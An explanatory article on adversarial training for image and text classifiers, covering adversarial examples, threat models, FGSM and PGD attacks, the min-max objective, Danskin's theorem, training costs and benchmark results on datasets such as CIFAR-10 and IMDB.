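# Adversarial training of image and text classifiers with projected gradient descent and word-substitution attacks

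## Adversarial examples and the idea of training on them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs, within fixed limits, so that the classifier tends to get them wrong, and the classifier learns to classify the altered versions correctly. Researchers first developed the method for images, where the attack shifts pixel colours slightly. They later applied it to text, where the attack usually swaps words for near-synonyms.

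Adversarial training addresses a weakness that ordinary test scores don't measure. A network can label almost every photograph in a test set correctly and still mislabel a slightly altered copy of one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes such copies as identical to the originals to the human eye.

### Two uses of one gradient

A neural network classifier takes an input $x$, such as a picture, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the input and on the network's weights $\theta$, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label.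 The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training holds the data fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move them in the direction that lowers the loss. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain that an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. In their example, adding noise too faint to see makes a network label a photograph of a pig as an airliner.

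In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such faint changes are enough, using only a weighted sum. If a score is the weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, then raising each value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative increases the score by $\epsilon m n$. No value moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the total effect grows with the number of values, and even a small colour picture has thousands. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same method to work.

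Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, computed to fool the network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

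### The datasets

Eight public datasets supply most of the evidence on the subject.

| Dataset | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit | The digit |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour image | One of 10 classes of animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 colour image | One of 100 classes |
| ImageNet | Larger photograph | One of 1,000 classes |
| IMDB | Film review, often several paragraphs | Positive or negative |
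| Yelp | Customer review of a business | Positive or negative |
| MR | Single sentence from a film review | Positive or negative |
| SNLI | Two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis | Whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither |

### What the attacker may do and know

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a classifier gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, defines this formally. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a change $\delta$ succeeds if it belongs to the set of allowed changes $\Delta$ and the classifier's top label for $x + \delta$ differs from $y$. A computer can check both conditions, but not whether $y$ is still the right label for $x + \delta$. Researchers choose $\Delta$ on the assumption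 that it is, and for text that assumption is often doubtful.

The threat model specifies which alterations an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the training data, and can use the model's weights to compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but it tests a defence against the worst case, and Croce and colleagues adopt it for their benchmark.

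Hiding a network's weights does not fully protect it, because adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained small MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, then altered test digits so that one network misclassified all of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9% of those digits. Its error rose to 43% when the changes were made roughly two-thirds larger, while random noise of the same size caused an error of 2.7%. An attacker without access to a model's weights can therefore train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original model.

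### Limits on images

A colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. Attacks are most commonly limited in their $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single value. The maximum allowed is called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$.

A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the 255-step scale, or about 3% of the range. It is written as a fraction because networks usually receive the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, since attacks clip their results to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The budget does not limit how many values may change, so all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by the full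 8 steps. Even if values change only in whole steps, there are up to $17^{3072}$ candidate images, a number with almost 3,800 digits. That is too many to try one by one, so attacks use gradients to guide the search.

The other common limit is on the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image can change every value by a little over 2/255 or change a single value by half its range. A change of 8/255 to every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, far over that budget, so robustness figures under the two limits are not comparable.

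Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets that most later work uses: an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. On MNIST the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, almost ten times 8/255, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under larger changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget above 0.5 could turn any image into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

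These norms are a convenient approximation of what a person would not notice, but they leave out many changes that a person would ignore, such as a slight rotation or a shift in colour balance. Croce and colleagues therefore call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Why text needs a different limit

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two obstacles to applying this scheme to text. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and there is no gradient with respect to a word, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's color can. Networks convert each word into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for that vector. However, a step along the gradient generally leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

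Readers also notice every change to a text, and a single word can reverse the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) conclude that adversarial examples in text cannot be defined as indistinguishable from the original, and they list four kinds of limit to use instead. They illustrate each limit with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

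- Meaning: "a winter's day" violates it.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" violates it.
- Overlap of characters: a version full of misspellings and stray symbols violates it.
- Lack of suspicion: "Am I gonna compare thee" violates it, because a reader would suspect tampering.

Word-substitution attacks mostly approximate these limits with a synonym set, which lists the replacements allowed for a given word, and a cap on how many words may change. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) allowed changes to at most 20% of the words in an IMDB review and 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis. In one review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The network's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. SNLI hypotheses average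 nine words, so the cap allows two substitutions in a hypothesis of average length, but replacing only "runner" with "racer" changed one prediction from entailment to contradiction.

There are fewer candidates than for images, but still too many to enumerate. A text with twenty replaceable words and eight synonyms for each has $9^{20}$ possible versions, about $10^{19}$.

The weakest assumption in word-substitution attacks is that the correct label stays the same. Morris and colleagues found an attack that turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that calls the second version negative has arguably made no mistake, so the altered text does not meet the definition of an adversarial example. More rarely, a substitution keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a task of telling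 modern from early modern English.

### Counting successes and failures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run a specified attack, such as AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers), and count the inputs that are still labeled correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. Certified robustness means there is a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer on a given input. The share of test inputs with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

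Papers on text more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The denominator needs checking because the rate depends on which inputs are counted. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only reviews that their network had classified correctly, and succeeded on 97% of them. The network's clean accuracy was 90%, so it would get about 900 of 1,000 ordinary reviews right, and the attack would flip about 873 of those, leaving a robust accuracy of about 2.7%. Dividing the same 873 successes by all 1,000 reviews would give a success rate of 87%.

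### The shared objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, for images and text alike, looks for the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry and colleagues put this into a formula, which with $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

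The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$ after a change $\delta$, measured against the original correct label $y$.
- $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}$ picks the change that makes this loss largest, out of the set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. This search is the inner maximisation, and it is the attacker's problem. For text, $x+\delta$ stands for the sentence after substitution, and $\Delta$ depends on the sentence.
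- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is the expected value: it averages the result over inputs and their labels, which in practice means over the training set.
- $\min_{\theta}$ chooses the weights for which that average is smallest. This is the trainer's problem.

With an average over random changes in place of the maximum, the formula describes ordinary data augmentation, as Mądry and colleagues remark in the lecture notes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks with two variants of random noise and found that it gave little or no protection against attack. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

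If the inner maximum, the largest cross-entropy loss over all allowed changes to an input, is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), no allowed change can fool the classifier on that input. When a classifier answers wrongly, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label's probability is at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps on the pixels, and synonym search both return the worst change they find, but a worse one may exist. The robustness gained from training therefore depends heavily on the strength of the attack used.

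### Where the idea came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004. The name dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that image networks were vulnerable too. For each image, they used a slow general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would produce a chosen wrong label.

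They also tried training on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on clean images. They kept a pool of these examples, continuously replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images. The optimiser required too much computation for larger experiments.

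Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle a year later with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient step per example. This was fast enough to run throughout training, so they continually regenerated the examples against the current weights and counted clean and altered inputs equally in the loss. Error on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first comparison. Average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

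Mądry and colleagues took the min-max formula from robust optimisation, a field they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and used it to make sense of such recipes. They treated FGSM as a crude one-step attempt at the inner maximisation. The formula also shows why the examples need renewing, since the maximum depends on $\theta$ and every update to the weights can move it.

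Alzantot and colleagues tried to defend their IMDB classifier by training on a fixed set of adversarial examples. They generated 1,000 adversarial reviews against the original network, added them to the training set, and trained a new network from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but on test reviews it was no more robust to the attack than the original.

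## How adversarial images are made and how a network is trained on them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to change an image. FGSM computes this gradient once, while PGD takes several steps and recomputes it at each one.

### FGSM: one step

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that $g_i$ is the slope of the loss in colour value $i$. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly what a straight-line extrapolation predicts:

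$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without moving any value by more than $\epsilon$. This is the weighted-sum argument again, with slopes in place of weights, so the best change is $+\epsilon$ where the slope is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. This gives the FGSM formula of Goodfellow and colleagues:

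$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value $i$. The step depends only on the sign of each slope. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, moving one value does not reduce how far the others can move.

For example, a linear classifier with weights $(2, -3, 1)$ outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of its three inputs is positive. For the input $(0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$, the score is $1.0 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8$, and "yes" is correct. FGSM must lower the score to raise the loss, so it lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second.

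| $\epsilon$ | Altered input | Score | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | -0.4 | 0.91 |

The score falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 6, so the answer flips once $\epsilon$ exceeds $0.8/6$, or about 0.13.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one, a logistic regression model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

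The straight-line extrapolation is much less reliable for deep networks. Many image networks are piecewise linear: their output consists of many flat pieces joined at creases. The extrapolation holds over the whole step only if an image and its FGSM version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that there are more creases in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The slope at the start of the step can therefore be a poor estimate of the slope at its end.

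On a wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained normally, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 32.7%. PGD with the same budget and 20 steps reduced it to 3.5%.

### PGD: many small steps

PGD repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\bigr)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves an image that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) The attack runs as follows.

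1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the valid colour range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has taken $K$ steps.

For example, a colour value that is 100 in the original image may end anywhere from 92 to 108 if the budget is 8. If the random start leaves it at 100 and its slope stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. It stays there for as long as the slope is positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn the slope negative, the next step takes it down to 106. FGSM would have moved the value to 108 in a single step and left it there.

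The number and size of the steps have to fit the budget. A value that starts at 92 can rise no higher than 106 in seven steps of 2.

Under an $\ell_2$ limit, projected gradient descent usually takes steps of fixed length in the direction of the gradient. If the total change to the image is longer than $\epsilon$ after a step, the projection scales it down to length $\epsilon$.

PGD differs from an earlier attack, the Basic Iterative Method, only in its random start, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. They trace the random start to work on gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause an attack to fail and make a model look robust when it isn't. If the gradient is misleading at the original image, it helps to start a short distance away. A random start also makes each run different, so an attacker can run PGD several times on one image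 and keep the most damaging result.

### How close PGD gets to the worst case

Gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though a larger loss exists elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

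The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the region. The directions to them from the original image were close to perpendicular. Between two maxima, the loss dipped but remained well above the loss at a random point. This means that many different changes to an image can produce a high loss, and the ones PGD finds are about equally harmful.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients of the loss will find changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist that whole class of attacks. They acknowledged that their search could have missed a rare, isolated maximum with a far higher loss. Restarts mattered more than the clustering might suggest. Their robust MNIST network classified 91.8% of test digits correctly after one 100-step run per digit, but 89.3%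 when the attack had 20 restarts.

A separate problem is that cross-entropy measures error only indirectly. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of seminar slides by Cevher, argues that maximising it can produce a weak attack. Suppose one change to an image gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and splits the rest evenly among nine other labels. The loss is 1.20, but the network still answers correctly. Another change gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong label 0.50. The loss is only 0.80, but the network answers incorrectly. A search for the highest loss therefore chooses the first change.

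Cevher's alternative takes each wrong label in turn, searches for the change to the image that raises that label's score furthest above the correct label's, and keeps the change with the largest gap. If the gap is positive, the network misclassifies the changed image. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so this method needs nine searches per image instead of the one that PGD needs.

### The training loop

Adversarial training puts PGD inside the ordinary training procedure. For each small batch of training images, it does the following.

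1. Give each image its own random change $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Run the altered images forward through the network to get the loss, then run the calculation backward to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each $\delta$ by $\alpha$ times the sign of that gradient, and clip it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ attack steps, without touching the weights.
5. Run the final altered images forward with their original labels, and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights.
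6. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, throw the altered images away, and go on to the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. They ran PGD once per image in each pass through the data, without restarts, because the next pass would bring a new random start anyway. The recipe hasn't changed much. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 and a different loss function in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

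Step 5 treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the attack computed it from the weights that are about to change. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the training gradient can't account for how the attack would change with the weights. They also tried smooth attacks, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, for which the training gradient can account for this change, but training on those improved the network less.

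### Why the gradient at the worst input works

The quantity that training should reduce is the worst-case loss $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. It isn't obvious that step 5 computes its gradient, since a change in the weights also moves the worst input. The justification is a result from the 1960s, Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

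$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights can be computed by finding the worst input, meaning the allowed input with the highest loss, and differentiating the loss with that input held fixed. A small change in the weights changes the loss at this input and may also shift the worst input slightly. The shift has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss because, at a maximum, no small allowed change to the input can raise the loss to first order.

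This is easy to check for the linear classifier. Its lowest score under attack is $w\cdot x - \epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, where $w$ is the list of weights. The slope of this score with respect to $w_i$ is $x_i - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the three slopes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which are the values of the worst input in the table. Feeding in that input and treating it as fixed gives the same slopes.

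The same expression shows that adversarial training of a linear model subtracts from the score a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. This resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the adversarial penalty is inside the loss, so it can fade once the model is confident enough, whereas weight decay never does. Their MNIST networks trained well against a budget of 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

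Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. The least serious is that common components, such as the ReLU (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), put kinks in the loss, which the theorem assumes is smooth. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still requires a truly optimal attack.

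PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst input, and a poor attack can give a useless gradient for training. The same paper gives the example of a network with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\max(\theta x', 0)^2$, where the attacker may choose any $x'$ between $-1$ and $1$. At $\theta = 1$ the worst input is $x' = 1$, where gradient descent correctly reduces $\theta$. But the slope in $x'$ is zero at $x' = 0$, so a gradient attack can stall there. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero there, so training stops.

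Mądry and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The update then reduces the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but this does not guarantee a lower loss for the other allowed changes.

The assumption of a single worst change is the one that led to a mistake. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any worst input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed that this is false when several changes tie. Cevher, who worked with them, gives a tiny counterexample. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ anywhere from $-1$ to $1$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$,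 every $\delta$ ties at a loss of zero. If training uses $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, so the step moves $\theta$ below zero. The attacker then switches to $\delta = -1$, and the worst-case loss rises above zero, however small the step is.

The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. The subtle error is the inference that the loss must therefore fall when they move the opposite way. If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, it can rise in both directions, as $|\theta|$ does at zero.

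Near-ties don't seem to be rare in a large network, though exact ties may be. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses, which fits the results of the 100,000 restarts. When two maxima are nearly tied, a step that lowers one can raise the other above it.

Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method uses a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input to approximate the steepest direction of descent for the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales signals using statistics of the current batch) gained robustness faster early in training with this method than with PGD. Ordinary PGD training did better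 on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are more common. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

So the case for step 5 is mostly empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but that the method tends to work against the type of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily on both datasets. This is limited evidence, because a stronger attack than the one used in training could find images with a higher loss.

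### Remaking the examples

Because step 6 throws the altered images away, an image that comes up 100 times during training gets 100 different changes.

Adversarial images made at the start of training would be almost useless for training the network by the end, as results from Mądry and colleagues show. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD and tested a PGD-trained network of the same design on the altered images. The PGD-trained network classified 86.0% of them correctly, compared with 87.3% of clean images. When they attacked the PGD-trained network directly with PGD, its accuracy was 50.0%.

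When the training set changes in response to the classifier, training may never settle. For example, suppose a feature equals $+0.1$ for one class and $-0.1$ for the other, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by 0.2 against the correct class, so its sign now indicates the wrong label. Retraining on the altered inputs makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Ignoring the feature would be stable, but this procedure never reaches that solution.

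Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating in this way may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. Their proof assumes that each player responds as well as possible to the other's last move. The loop above takes only one small weight step between attacks, which should reduce the oscillation, but it is not guaranteed to converge either.

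### Replacing clean images or mixing them in

Mądry and colleagues replaced every clean image with its altered version, as the min-max formula requires. Because the allowed changes include making no change, the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than the clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also lowers the upper bound on the clean loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues had instead mixed the two:

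$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the clean image, not the PGD step size. Their equal weighting was a first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try others. A larger $\alpha$ favours clean accuracy over robustness.

A mixed loss is now common. Bartoldson and colleagues use one called TRADES, which sums the loss on the clean image and a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions. They set the coefficient that controls the penalty's strength to 5. Only the output on the clean image is compared with the label directly, so the network is trained to classify the clean image correctly and give the altered one the same answer.

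Mixing can also save computation if only some of the images are attacked. In *Fast AdvProp* (2022), attacking a share $p$ of the images with $K$ steps multiplies the training computation by $pK + 1$, so attacking one image in five with five steps would double it.

### What the attack costs

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. $K$ attack steps therefore add $K$ forward-backward passes to every update, and Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the simpler figure of $K$ times.

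Bartoldson and colleagues measured compute more finely, using one forward pass as the unit. A normal backward pass counts as two units because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals passing between layers. An attack step doesn't use the weight gradients, so its backward pass counts as one unit and the whole step as two. An ordinary update takes three units. Seven-step PGD training therefore takes $7\times 2 + 3 = 17$ units per update, or 5.7 times as much compute as ordinary training. Their own recipe takes 27 units, nine times as much as ordinary training, because the TRADES loss requires extra passes for the clean images.

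Measured times fall between these estimates. Shafahi and colleagues reported that ordinary training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long. Adversarial training on ImageNet, which has larger images, took far more computation, and they cite two earlier efforts that needed 53 and 128 GPUs.

"Free" adversarial training shortens training by computing the weight gradient and the pixel gradient in the same backward pass, which adds little computation. It then updates the weights and the changes to the images together. It trains on each batch $m$ times in a row so that the changes can build up, and cuts the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor. With $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, about a seventh of the time for the PGD-trained network used as a comparison. Robustness was about the same. The "free" network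 scored 86.0% on clean images and 46.8% under 20-step PGD, against 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-trained one. Larger $m$ lowers clean accuracy, which fell to 83.9% at $m = 10$.

Using a single attack step also reduces computation, but this makes training prone to sudden collapse. In 2026 multi-step training still had a small lead. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that reaches 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Only a multi-step PGD method did better in its comparison, and it required several times as much computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes dropping the search for adversarial examples altogether. It uses the pattern of active units to find the directions in which a network amplifies changes most, and penalises the network's response along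 them.

### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues first tested how large a network has to be for this kind of training to work. On MNIST they began with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks had good clean accuracy after ordinary training, but after PGD training at a budget of 0.3 they gave the same answer for every image.

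That outcome makes sense under the min-max objective. A network that always assigns a probability of one tenth to each digit has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below 2.3, ignoring the image is the best it can do. Larger networks avoided this outcome, and the worst-case loss kept falling as size increased.

Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the classifier has to separate boxes around the points, which may take a much more complicated boundary.

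The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with a version ten times wider, each trained in three ways. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
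| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The wide network trained on FGSM images classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean ones, but got every PGD image wrong. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to other attacks. They add that when the allowed perturbation is smaller, the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

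Widening the network raised accuracy after PGD training by 7.9 percentage points on clean images but only 2.1 points on images attacked with 20-step PGD.

The MNIST results were much stronger. With ordinary training, the chosen network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. With PGD training, it had 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and to 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. These attacks stayed within the perturbation budget used in training.

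Part of that success is specific to MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the robust network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer made three copies of the image and set every pixel below a brightness threshold to zero, using a different threshold for each copy. Thresholding removes small changes to dark pixels, which suits digits that are almost pure black and white. It would help much less with photographs, where the mid-tones matter. Thresholding was also not enough by itself. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

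On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. An attacker without access to the weights did less damage. The robust network was 64.2% accurate on seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of it, compared with 50.0% when the same attack used its own gradients. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% at the same perturbation budget, under the more demanding AutoAttack.

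## How the robustness of image classifiers is measured

The share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under an attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a different attack might succeed where this one failed. A misclassification is conclusive, since anyone can check that the altered image stays within the perturbation budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that works.

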